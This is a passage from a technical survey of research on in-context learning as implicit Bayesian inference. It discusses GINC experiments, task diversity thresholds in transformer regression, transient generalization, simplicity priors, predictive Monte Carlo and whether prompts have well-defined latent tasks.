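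This agrees with the intuition behind the theorem but does not strictly test it. GINC has 100 hidden states, so ε_start is at least log 100, or about 4.6. With three-token examples, tokens would have to contribute an average of more than 1.5 each for the theorem to guarantee anything. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may also violate the assumption about how examples begin. In-context learning still worked, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

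"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" also tests the effect of example length on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. On short test passages, five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for five short ones, even though the short ones looked more like the test passages. Repeating the short examples to lengthen the prompt gave 69.6%. Longer examples did better, as predicted, but a difference of 0.9 points is weak evidence.

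*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* repeats the GINC experiment with new models. Longer examples again made learning faster, and the task prior inferred from the models' learning curves was roughly uniform, like the true one. However, models with one or two layers did not learn in context at all, despite training on the same data with about the same amount of computation, so suitable data are not enough to produce in-context learning.

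### What the ablations show

Xie and colleagues attribute in-context learning to long-range coherence, which a document has because one concept governs all of it. They support this with three ablations, all on a four-layer transformer:

- After training on a single concept, accuracy did not improve with more examples.
- After training on random transitions, in which every token could follow every other, in-context learning failed.
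- After normal training, the model failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data.

The single-concept result hardly favours this explanation over others, because with only one concept there is almost nothing to learn from more examples, as with the single fair coin. Training on random transitions does rule out the idea that varied sequences are enough for in-context learning, but it also removes nearly every other regularity on which a rival theory might depend.

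The failure on unseen concepts is more informative, because a Bayesian predictor with a prior on only the five training concepts would also fail there. A network that had learned a general method for estimating transition probabilities from the prompt would have succeeded.

*From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) makes a better-controlled comparison using a much simpler language model, continuous bag of words, which ignores word order and predicts each word from the average of the others in its sentence. In the artificial training text, each country had a capital and a currency, and each sentence dealt with only one of these relations. The model then had to continue a list of countries and capitals with a capital, and a list of countries and currencies with a currency. It always succeeded when half of the training sentences contained two pairs from the same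 relation and the rest contained none. It was right about half the time when half of the sentences contained a single pair, the rest contained none, and the other words gave no clue to the relation.

The model could learn the capitals and currencies from either type of text, but the second type lacked evidence that pairs of the same kind occur together, which is what Xie and colleagues mean by coherence. This result supports the claim about the data more directly than the GINC ablations do, though Wibisono and Wang stress that transformers need not work the same way.

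### Rival explanations from the data

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, propose different causes. Natural data are bursty, meaning that an item such as a person's name appears several times in a short stretch and then not for a long while. They also contain very many rare items. To test these properties, the team trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In bursty sequences, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. At test time, the team used two characters that the network had never seen, randomly labelled 0 and 1.

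The transformers learned these new labels from context only if the training data were bursty and included many rare characters. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, as did giving each character several possible labels. Chan and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues among those who suggest that models merely draw on what they saw in training, and say that success on new characters counts against this view.

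The Bayesian account can treat burstiness as a latent structure, in which the unobserved variable is the set of characters in play, but this doesn't explain the results. On a bursty training sequence, a network can either remember a character's label or copy it from earlier in the sequence, and both methods give the same answer. The posterior predictive on the training data therefore cannot determine which method the network will use on a new character. Having many rare characters seems to matter because of how networks learn, since it makes the characters' labels harder to memorise.

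The effect of training time supports the same conclusion. Some of Chan and colleagues' networks first relied on the context and later shifted towards memorised labels, although the data had not changed. *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites later work in which in-context learning also faded with continued training. Its own experiments suggest that burstiness is not enough, since the examples within a context must also contrast with one another for a model to do more than copy their labels indiscriminately.

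The effect of architecture also differed between the two sets of experiments. LSTMs outperformed transformers on GINC but never did better than chance on the handwritten characters. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs benefit from their similarity to hidden Markov models. If so, results on GINC may understate how much architecture matters.

On real text, the best evidence concerns parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) detected these pairs by training a model briefly on one phrase and checking whether it then predicted the other better. Chen, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. In-context accuracy, measured as the margin over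 chance, fell by 51%. It fell by only 1.5% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and by 17.5% when they disrupted other long-range dependencies.

A shared latent task would produce two phrases that follow the same template, so this result makes the coherence explanation more specific without overturning it. But the models had already been trained on normal text. The altered text may have taught them that patterns tend to break off, which is different from never having learned to follow patterns.

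A narrower explanation is that in-context learning comes from literal repetition, which rewards a model for copying. Chen and colleagues still found a drop of 38% when they spared exact repetitions. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models from scratch and left out of the loss every token that could be predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token. That removed almost a third of the training signal, and the models became much worse at copying. But on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, they averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for normally trained models. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, they did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

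### Tasks made of reusable parts

GINC's coherence may also be unrealistic. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, point out that Xie and colleagues implicitly assume that similar text about different entities appears side by side. A real biography is mostly about one person, but a GINC document moves from one entity to another while the pattern of properties stays the same, so it already looks something like a few-shot prompt.

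A theory with a fixed list of concepts also has trouble explaining how models learn new tasks. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions that GPT-3 learned an invented classification in which sports counted as animals and vegetables as sports, and suggests that a concept might be a combination of several latent variables. Hahn and Goyal develop a similar idea, in which a grammar builds documents out of reusable operations, such as "the capital of" or "repeat this for each item", and a task is any combination of them. They prove that as the prompt grows, an ideal predictor's total number of mistakes is at most proportional to the length of the task's description plus a penalty for expressing repetition. The reasoning resembles that behind the log(1/w) bound on a Bayesian's total loss, because a task with a short description has a high prior probability.

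They then trained transformers on several artificial datasets. Those trained on a mixture of five hidden Markov models, closely based on GINC, could not do the in-context tasks. Those trained on compositional documents were almost perfect on the simplest tasks and above chance on the hardest. The tests were harder than GINC's own, so this does not contradict the earlier success, but it shows that a mixture of a few concepts is too limited a model of the data to explain how flexibly language models learn from prompts. The networks trained on compositional documents could even combine functions that had never occurred together in a training document. The five-concept transformer's failure on new concepts gave no reason to expect this.

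## Which prior a trained transformer follows

Hahn and Goyal's networks coped with new tasks, while Xie and colleagues' transformer failed on them. A Bayesian predictor could do either, depending on its prior. For any predictor, some prior fits its forecasts, so the useful question about a trained transformer is which prior it follows.

When researchers generate the training tasks themselves, two priors are natural candidates. The memorizing prior gives equal probability to every task that occurred in training and none to any other task. The generalizing prior is the wider distribution from which the researchers drew those tasks. Suppose someone made the two coins from the earlier example by choosing their biases at random between 0 and 1, and happened to get 1/3 and 2/3. After ten heads in a row, the memorizing forecast of another head is 0.67, because neither coin has a chance of heads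 above 2/3. The generalizing forecast is 11/12, or 0.92.

Most experiments on this question use linear regression. In its simplest form, a task is a slope w, and each example in the prompt is a pair (x, y) with y = wx plus random noise. Suppose the noise has variance σ² = 0.25 and slopes come from a standard normal distribution, but training used only two of them, −1 and 0.5. The prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 1.5, and the model has to predict y for a second input, also x = 1.

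Under the memorizing prior, each training slope gets a weight proportional to exp[−(y − wx)² / 2σ²]. That is exp(−2), or 0.135, for the slope 0.5, and exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, for the slope −1. Nearly all the posterior probability goes to 0.5, so the forecast is 0.50. Under the generalizing prior, the average of the posterior has an exact formula, known as ridge regression:

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.20.

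| Prompt | Memorizing forecast | Generalizing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| x = 1, y = 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| x = 1, y = 1.5, four times over | 0.50 | 1.41 |

The memorizing forecast is better if the prompt comes from one of the training tasks, because a y of 1.5 must then be mostly noise. But the memorizing predictor stays at 0.50 no matter how many examples it gets, even if the prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 1.5.

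### Regression with a limited number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of these predictors a transformer resembles. Each task was a list of eight coefficients, one for each input dimension. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution and trained an eight-layer transformer on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each sequence used one of the tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. Training minimised squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean of the posterior predictive. The memorizing predictor had the lowest achievable training loss regardless of the number of tasks.

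With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and clearly outperformed the memorizing predictor on new tasks, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than necessary. With 32,768 training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorizing predictor still did worse.

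When there were few tasks, more training sequences per task brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and additional sequences made the network more like ridge regression. Too little training therefore does not seem to explain why the network failed to memorize so many tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the point of reversal the task diversity threshold. They found it in the same place whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of training steps. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not move when they trained it four times as long.

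The transformer did better than it would have by roughly memorizing the tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each point in the memorizing prior with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this smoothed predictor. A built-in bias toward ridge regression alone doesn't explain the results either. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, training on sufficiently diverse tasks produced the predictor that was optimal for that distribution.

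The threshold also depends on the network, so the training distribution alone does not determine which prior a trained transformer will follow. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold, and additional layers raised it in the small network. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, a modest increase given how fast the space of possible tasks grows.

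### What turns on the word "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues describe the network above the threshold as "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution", shortened to "non-Bayesian" in their title. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues agree about what the network predicts, but they reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) that ridge regression is optimal for the distribution the training tasks came from, so the network is Bayesian under that prior.

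The argument from the training loss implies that a well-trained network should predict with the prior in its training mixture, which is the memorizing prior. Above the threshold it does not, so Raventós and colleagues are right that this argument cannot explain why the network learns new tasks. Calling the network Bayesian under the generalizing prior describes its predictions accurately but does not explain where that prior came from. The training loss cannot have favoured it, since the memorizing predictor has a lower loss.

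The description is still testable, since the network could have failed to match the generalizing prior, as it failed to match the smoothed one. But a theory has to predict which of the two priors a network will follow, so that we don't choose between them after seeing the result.

### Generalization that fades with training

Such a theory has to account for training time as well as the number of tasks. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning often appears during training and then disappears. The networks were trained on synthetic data, where they could succeed either by using the context or by storing answers in their weights. Chan and colleagues had seen the same shift in some of their networks trained on handwritten characters.

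The same thing happens in regression. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and later specialise to those tasks. Raventós and colleagues had observed this in their small networks below the threshold, whose forecasts approached those of ridge regression and then moved away. For up to about 1,000 tasks, the training step at which the forecasts came closest grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks.

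Transience is hard to explain with a Bayesian account that assigns a network a single prior, because the training distribution and its posterior predictive stay the same throughout training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that transience occurs because the balance between loss and complexity changes, so that training first favours a simple solution and later a more complicated one that fits better.

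### Training as inference over predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues turned this idea into a formula and tested it in three settings. In each setting, they drew between 4 and 4,096 tasks and trained small transformers on them.

| Setting | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mixture of ball types | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws so far | Counts each type in the prompt, after adding one to every count |
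| Linear regression | A list of coefficients | Averages the training lists in the same way | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Recalls the labels of similar training items and ignores the context | Copies the labels of similar items in the context |

They assume that a network's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. The weights are probabilities that measure how strongly training has favoured each predictor, and they do not change as the network reads a prompt. Bayesian inference therefore appears twice, because each predictor updates on the prompt and training updates the weights.

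The log odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one are

log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

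The first half of the formula is the evidence from the training data. An ideal Bayesian would gain ΔL from each new sequence, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Wurgaft and colleagues assume networks learn less efficiently. If a network's excess loss falls in proportion to 1/N^α, summing that loss over training gives an effective amount of data proportional to N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence.

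The other half is a prior that favours simple predictors. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. The usual form gives a predictor with complexity K a probability proportional to 2^(−K). Wurgaft and colleagues raise K to the power β to account for the difference between what is simple to program and what is simple for a transformer.

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simplicity prior dominates and the network generalizes. As N grows, the evidence can overcome the penalty on the memorizing predictor, and the network begins to memorize. This would explain transient generalization. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor has more to store, which increases its penalty. ΔL also shrinks, because a larger sample of tasks looks more like the distribution it came from. Both changes delay memorization, possibly beyond the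 end of training. On this view, the task diversity threshold is the number of tasks above which training ends before memorization begins.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

N* = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2 / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

N* can grow quickly as tasks are added. With invented values of 0.5 for α, 100 for the whole complexity penalty, and 0.1 for γΔL, N* is 1,000², or one million steps. If additional tasks double the penalty and halve ΔL, N* rises to 4,000², or 16 million. The formula predicts that the time to memorization grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and that memorization may never happen if ΔL is close enough to zero.

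### How well the theory fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants separately to each of 72 grids. Each grid contained 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks but the same context length, number of dimensions and network width. They fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time, and kept the rest for testing. The formula reproduced the networks' forecasts closely, with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns and 92% agreement in classification. This is an impressive fit for three constants, since fitting a separate weight at every checkpoint would have needed more than 900 for many of the grids. It is weaker evidence that the formula can predict new results, because the withheld combinations come from the same grids as the fitted ones.

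The prediction about time is a stronger test. In the urn setting, the time to memorization did grow faster than the number of tasks, and the formula predicted it well for most of the range. Observing the change with 512 urns took up to ten million training steps. At the two largest numbers of urns, however, the networks memorized more slowly than predicted. (The square-root growth that Raventós and colleagues found does not contradict this. They timed the closest approach to ridge regression, whereas N* is the later moment at which the memorizing predictor becomes the better description.)

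According to the formula, a network should also eventually match the memorizing predictor completely if that predictor has a lower loss, but many networks trained with a constant learning rate did not. Gradually lowering the rate helped, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the rate rose over the first 500 steps of training and failed when it rose over the first 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for this.

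They also dispute the claim that above the threshold more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. With 256 or 512 regression tasks, their networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor during training, but faster towards the memorizing one. They infer that with enough training the networks would probably end up following the memorizing predictor. This is possible, but those numbers of tasks are well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured in their own networks, and the networks did still move closer to ridge regression. It remains in dispute what would happen after much longer training than either group has attempted.

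A more basic limitation is that the formula allows for only two predictors. It leaves out an early phase of training in which neither fits, and Wurgaft and colleagues set the end of this phase by a rule of thumb. Training may also end with a strategy that matches neither predictor. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that after in-context learning disappears, networks settle on a hybrid of using the context and using stored information, whereas the memorizing predictor for classification ignores the context.

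### Is the simplicity prior measured or fitted?

If the complexity penalty could take any value, the theory could accommodate almost any pattern of memorization, but Wurgaft and colleagues measured part of the penalty independently. They wrote each predictor as a short Python program, added the data it needs, such as the table of all the training urns, and compressed the two together with four standard tools. They took the smallest compressed size as their estimate of K. This measurement uses no transformer and no fitting, and it shows why the memorizing predictor becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows.

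The exponent β, however, is fitted to the networks' forecasts, and it has a large effect. If K_M is 10,000 bits, the penalty is 10,000 with β = 1 but 100 with β = 0.5. Without β, the formula penalises complexity far too heavily. The best-fitting value also falls as networks get wider. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret this as a weaker preference for simplicity in larger models, which is reasonable, but they inferred it from the fit.

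In three classification grids, the measured complexities did not fit the networks' behavior at all. The networks memorized when there were few tasks, although the memorizing and generalizing programs compressed to about the same size. The fit was good after the researchers multiplied the generalizing program's size by five in those grids. They call this change a heuristic, and it clearly adjusts the account to match results they already had. Copying a label from the context may be hard for a transformer even though it takes only a few lines of Python, and file compression cannot detect that difficulty.

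So the direction of the preference is partly measured, but its strength is fitted. Carroll and colleagues instead measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which estimates roughly how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. This measure takes the architecture into account, but as Wurgaft and colleagues point out, it does not directly give the complexity of an ideal Bayesian predictor, so Carroll and colleagues' analysis remains qualitative. A convincing test would fit β to one set of networks, then use the same value to predict when networks of a different width or in a different setting will memorize.

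### Reading the prior off a model

All these comparisons measure which of two candidate priors gives forecasts closer to the network's. But different posteriors can give the same forecast, which Aswadi and colleagues illustrate with a regression on two inputs. The prompt has one example, in which both inputs are 1 and y is 1. One prior is normal, and the other is a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient a substantial chance of being zero. Under both, the posterior mean of the coefficients is (0.5, 0.5), so both predict zero on average for a new input of (1, −1).

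The posteriors behind this forecast have different shapes. The normal prior gives a forecast with a single peak around zero. Under the spike-and-slab prior, probably only one of the two inputs matters, so the forecast has two peaks, one on either side of zero. Raventós and colleagues used mean squared error between point forecasts, which cannot detect this difference. Comparing whole forecast distributions would detect it here, but would not help with a coin flip, whose forecast is a single probability.

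Longer sequences do separate such priors, as de Finetti's theorem implies. Aswadi and colleagues take advantage of this with a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which Fortini and Petrone introduced in statistics:

1. Give the model a prompt, which may be empty, and sample a next token from its forecast. Add the token to the sequence and repeat many times.
2. Estimate the task from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the fraction of heads.
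3. Repeat the whole procedure many times and collect the estimates.

The estimates are approximately samples from the model's prior if the prompt was empty, and from its posterior otherwise. Over long sequences, a predictor with the two-coin prior would almost always produce about one third or two thirds heads, while one with the uniform prior would produce every fraction of heads equally often.

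Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a transformer trained on coins whose biases were uniform between 0 and 1. With an empty prompt, the recovered prior was close to uniform. They then gave the network 32 flips, of which 5 were ones. The correct posterior is Beta(6, 28), which has a mean of 6/34, or 0.18, and a standard deviation of about 0.06. The distribution of estimates from 1,000 continuations, each 450 flips long, closely matched this posterior. This is stronger evidence for the claim about behaviour than a correct forecast of 0.18 alone, because the uncertainty around that value was also right.

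They then applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains. When there were few training tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated on them. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, it first approached the generalizing posterior during training and later moved back. The threshold and transient generalization are therefore not artefacts of comparing point forecasts. For the urns, the threshold was visible in the posterior but not in the forecasts after 16-draw prompts. They also trained the regression networks on log loss instead of squared error, so these effects do not depend on using squared error.

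When a network trained on only eight regression tasks was given prompts from new tasks, the posterior the method recovered matched neither candidate. The network may have had some other posterior, or its continuations may have been too far from exchangeable for the estimates to represent any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell which, because no practical test of the required conditions exists for trained networks. A match with a known posterior is reassuring, but that check is unavailable when the prior is unknown, which is when the method would be most useful.

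Language models are in that position, and Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method transfers to them. Falck and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because the martingale property that failed in their tests is one of the conditions that would make the method valid.

### When the model's prior is unknown

A language model can't be compared with a memorizing or a generalizing prior, because nobody can list the tasks in its training text, even assuming that text divides neatly into tasks. Ozelim and Zenil built their own prior by enumerating short programs.

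The prompts gave the models little basis for using this prior. They stated that a fixed program had produced the examples, but did not name the programming language, specify that shorter programs were more probable, or mention the limit of 13 instructions. Ozelim and Zenil therefore attribute a model's distance from their exact reference to both its updating and its default assumptions about what "a fixed program" means.

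The choice of test tasks also complicates the comparison. Ozelim and Zenil balanced the set by including equal numbers of outputs of different lengths and complexities, so many of the outputs are improbable under their prior. When the task was to continue an output, the reference lost an average of 2.65 bits per symbol, while a predictor that gives the three possible symbols equal probability loses only 1.59. A model could therefore be far from the reference partly because it predicted these tasks better.

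Predictions about where an output ends accounted for 89% of the models' divergence from the reference. None of the selected outputs was shorter than three symbols, but the reference gave a high probability to some ending earlier. Ozelim and Zenil repeated the comparison using only the probabilities of 0 and 1, which this selection could not distort in the same way. In 69 of 80 runs, the models were still further from the reference than the equal-probability predictor was. The selection therefore doesn't fully explain the mismatch, though the comparison covers only one particular prior.

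Another set of tasks tests updating more directly. The models saw a program's outputs for several inputs and had to predict its output for a new one. The examples had no noise, so each one permanently ruled out the programs that did not fit it. Once all the remaining programs agree on the answer, a Bayesian learner's answer can no longer change. The reference lost a correct answer about once for every nine it gained, but only at the first or second example, and it always recovered. The language models lost a correct answer about once for every two they gained. Of the tasks that a model had solved at some point, 24% ended with a wrong answer after eight examples.

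This looks like faulty updating, but a different prior could explain some of it. If the model's prior gave significant weight to longer programs, more candidates would remain after eight examples, and some of them might favour a wrong answer. Ozelim and Zenil accept that a reversal alone does not rule out every Bayesian prior.

They propose an experiment to help separate the models' updating from their assumptions. One group of prompts would stay unchanged, another would fully describe the machine, the prior and the length limit, and a third would also explain how the researchers selected the tasks. If the models moved much closer to the reference with this information, unfamiliar assumptions would explain much of the original gap. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model might interpret the prior correctly and still be unable to carry out a calculation over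 86 million programs.

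## Whether ordinary prompts have a latent task

In the experiments on coins, urns and regression, every prompt has a latent task because the researchers sampled a task to generate it. Web pages and most of the prompts that people type were not generated this way, so anyone applying the Bayesian account to them has to specify what the tasks are.

A well-defined latent task has to meet four conditions:

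- Existence: some variable, fixed for the whole prompt, determines how probable each example is.
- Uniqueness: only one choice of this variable fits the training distribution, apart from relabelling.
- Coverage: the task prior gives the prompt's task a probability above zero.
- Independence: once we know the task, the examples carry no further information about one another.

Three prompts illustrate how well these conditions hold. A translation prompt lists "cat → chat" and "dog → chien", then asks for "horse". A sentiment prompt gives film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". An invented-rule prompt uses a classification like the one GPT-3 learned, in which volleyball is an animal and onions are a sport.

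| Condition | Translation | Sentiment | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Roughly, since people judge reviews by different standards | Yes, in the writer's mind |
| Uniqueness | No: "English to French" or "animals in French" | No: "the reviewer's mood" or "whether to see the film" | No: many rules fit a few pairs |
| Coverage | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Only if tasks can combine familiar parts |
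| Independence | Not for the inputs, since animals follow animals | Not if the writer balances the labels | Not if the writer balances the labels |

The obvious problem with the invented rule is that the training data may not cover it. If a task is a complete rule and no training document follows the invented one, its prior probability is zero, and no number of examples can raise that probability. Xie and colleagues assume that the training data cover the task, but note that it is difficult to test whether a large dataset contains a given task.

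Less obviously, the examples in a prompt can depend on each other even when the task is known. Someone who knows that the task is French translation can still guess from "cat" and "dog" that another animal will follow. We can restore independence by making the task "translate the names of animals", but then the prompt has two candidate tasks. Often a weaker condition is enough. If the choice of inputs gives no information about the rule, only the answers need to be independent, given the inputs and the rule. The translation prompt meets this condition, but a sentiment prompt with four positive and four negative reviews does not, because after four positive and three negative labels we know the last one without reading the review.

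Even when the examples are independent, a model trained on other text may not treat them as independent. Xie and colleagues drew the examples in their GINC prompts independently, but accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples. An ideal predictor could also be sensitive to order here, because each stretch of text in GINC's training documents depends on the one before it.

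### One corpus, two sets of tasks

Suppose a corpus consists of three-sentence film reviews in which every sentence is either praise or complaint. We can describe this corpus by topic. Half of the reviews are about comedies, and each of their sentences is praise with probability 3/4. The other half are about horror films, for which the probability is 1/4.

We can also describe the corpus by author. One review in eight comes from an enthusiast who only praises, and one in eight from a cynic who only complains. The rest come from ordinary reviewers, who praise and complain equally often. The sentences are independent once we know the author, just as they are in the first description once we know the topic.

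The two descriptions give every possible review the same probability. Three sentences of praise have probability ½ × 27/64 + ½ × 1/64 = 7/32 under the topic description and 1/8 + 3/4 × 1/8 = 7/32 under the author description. Three complaints have the same probability by symmetry, and each of the six mixed reviews has probability 3/32 under both. The two descriptions must therefore make the same forecasts, although their posteriors look quite different.

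| Review so far | Comedy | Enthusiast | Ordinary reviewer | Forecast of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| praise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| praise, praise | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| praise, complaint | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A model with perfect forecasts on this corpus could be inferring the topic, inferring the author, or counting sentences of praise. These descriptions lead to different predictions only for reviews longer than any in the training data. After three sentences of praise, the probability of a fourth is 0.73 under the topic prior and 0.79 under the author prior.

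Longer training documents would rule out one of these two descriptions, but they would not make tasks unique in general. Suppose two authors each write about two topics. We can group the four combinations by topic or by author, and both groupings give every document the same probability, however long it is. If we required independence, the task would have to be the combination of topic and author, because knowing only one would still leave the other to be inferred from the text. But in real text, the same requirement would add the publication, the date and the writer's mood to the task, until nearly every document had a task of its own.

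### Defining a task by its long run

One reply is that the Bayesian account does not need a hidden variable. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) try to avoid what they call a "fictitious latent parameter". By de Finetti's theorem, the latent variable behind an infinite exchangeable sequence is a function of the sequence. In their example, a patient's mental state is what we would learn from an endless series of questions and answers, so uncertainty about it is uncertainty about the answers we have not yet seen.

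If the observations are exchangeable, this definition guarantees existence, uniqueness and independence. In the film corpus, the latent task becomes the share of praise in an endless review. That share is always 1/4 or 3/4 under the description by topic, and 0, 1/2 or 1 under the description by author, so the two descriptions differ in something observable. But a corpus of three-sentence reviews contains no evidence about endless ones, and having a trained model continue a review indefinitely would only show how the model extrapolates.

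The definition also applies only to exchangeable units, such as question-and-answer pairs. This excludes a prompt that runs from easy examples to hard ones, though the translation prompt can qualify if its order is arbitrary. The definition doesn't ensure coverage either, since a prior can still give zero probability to the long-run behaviour that the invented rule would produce.

### Building tasks from parts

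The invented rule is easier to explain if a model can assemble its task from familiar parts. Xie and colleagues suggest separating a concept into semantics and syntax, so that a model could handle a new pairing of the two. Hahn and Goyal go further with a grammar of reusable operations, in which a combination of D operations has a prior probability of at least exp(−ρD) for some constant ρ. They also assume that the grammar gives every string a nonzero probability. An ideal predictor can then learn a scrambled classification from a long enough prompt, though it should learn a natural one faster.

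The theory does not require a prompt to fit only one task, either. A list of countries and capitals could come from a process that alternates between capitals and largest cities, if the capital is also the largest city wherever the process gives the largest city. This explanation takes longer to describe, so it has a lower prior probability and gets less weight in the prediction.

The experiments support the emphasis on reusable parts. When Hahn and Goyal removed loops from the process that generated the training documents, in-context learning became impossible, while removing if-then instructions did not noticeably harm it. They also tested deleting every training document that contained a valid test prompt, which was fewer than 0.02% of the total. Accuracies with and without these documents were highly correlated, so the networks did not depend on having seen whole prompts.

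Even the largest network could not apply two functions in succession if they had never occurred in the same training document. The smallest network could do it once the prompts also showed the intermediate result before the answer.

For natural text, however, choosing tasks becomes a matter of choosing a grammar. "Capital of" may be a single operation or a combination of several, depending on the grammar, and this affects its description length. Hahn and Goyal leave the description lengths of such real-world concepts open. Without those lengths, the theory can explain why a model might learn an invented rule, but not how many examples the model should need to learn a particular rule.

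### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which the examples only show the model which familiar task to do, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. The team tested GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT model families on 16 classification datasets. When the labels were random, the examples contained no correct mapping, so they could help only through task recognition. The model had to learn the mapping when the labels were abstract, such as numbers, because the team reassigned them to the classes for each prompt.

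With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters beat chance after eight examples, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. Accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models grew or received more examples, whereas with abstract labels it rose in both cases. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the ordinary correct ones. Learning improved more on sentiment tasks than on natural language inference, the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

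This seems to show that large models can learn tasks outside their prior. But Pan and colleagues concede that such learning could be "an advanced form" of recognition, if models map the patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining. "Sort reviews by sentiment and call the groups 0 and 1" might be a new task, or a familiar one with arbitrary labels. The answer depends on how finely we divide tasks, so the experiment cannot settle whether the prior covers this one.

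In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the two abilities inside models by scoring attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads push the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and others push it towards the correct label within that set. Few of the highest-scoring heads were the same for both. Yang and colleagues call the first effect task recognition, but their definition is weaker than Pan and colleagues'. Recognition lifted accuracy above chance in the random-label tests, and knowing only that the answer is "positive" or "negative" would not do that.

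In small transformers trained on known tasks, the separation is clearer. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports that familiar and new tasks rely on nearly perpendicular directions in the network's internal state. In a network trained on rolls of biased dice, removing the directions for new tasks cancelled 96% of the improvement from context on those tasks, but only 4% on the main training tasks. Removing the directions for familiar tasks produced roughly the reverse pattern. However, the researchers chose the dice, so they knew which tasks were new.

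### What task vectors show

If a language model condenses a prompt into a summary of its task, researchers might be able to extract that summary. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried this on 18 simple tasks, including translation:

1. Give the model several examples, followed by a dummy query and an arrow.
2. Copy the internal state at the arrow from a middle layer. This list of numbers is the task vector.
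3. Give the model a new query and an arrow with no examples, and put the vector in place of the state at the arrow.

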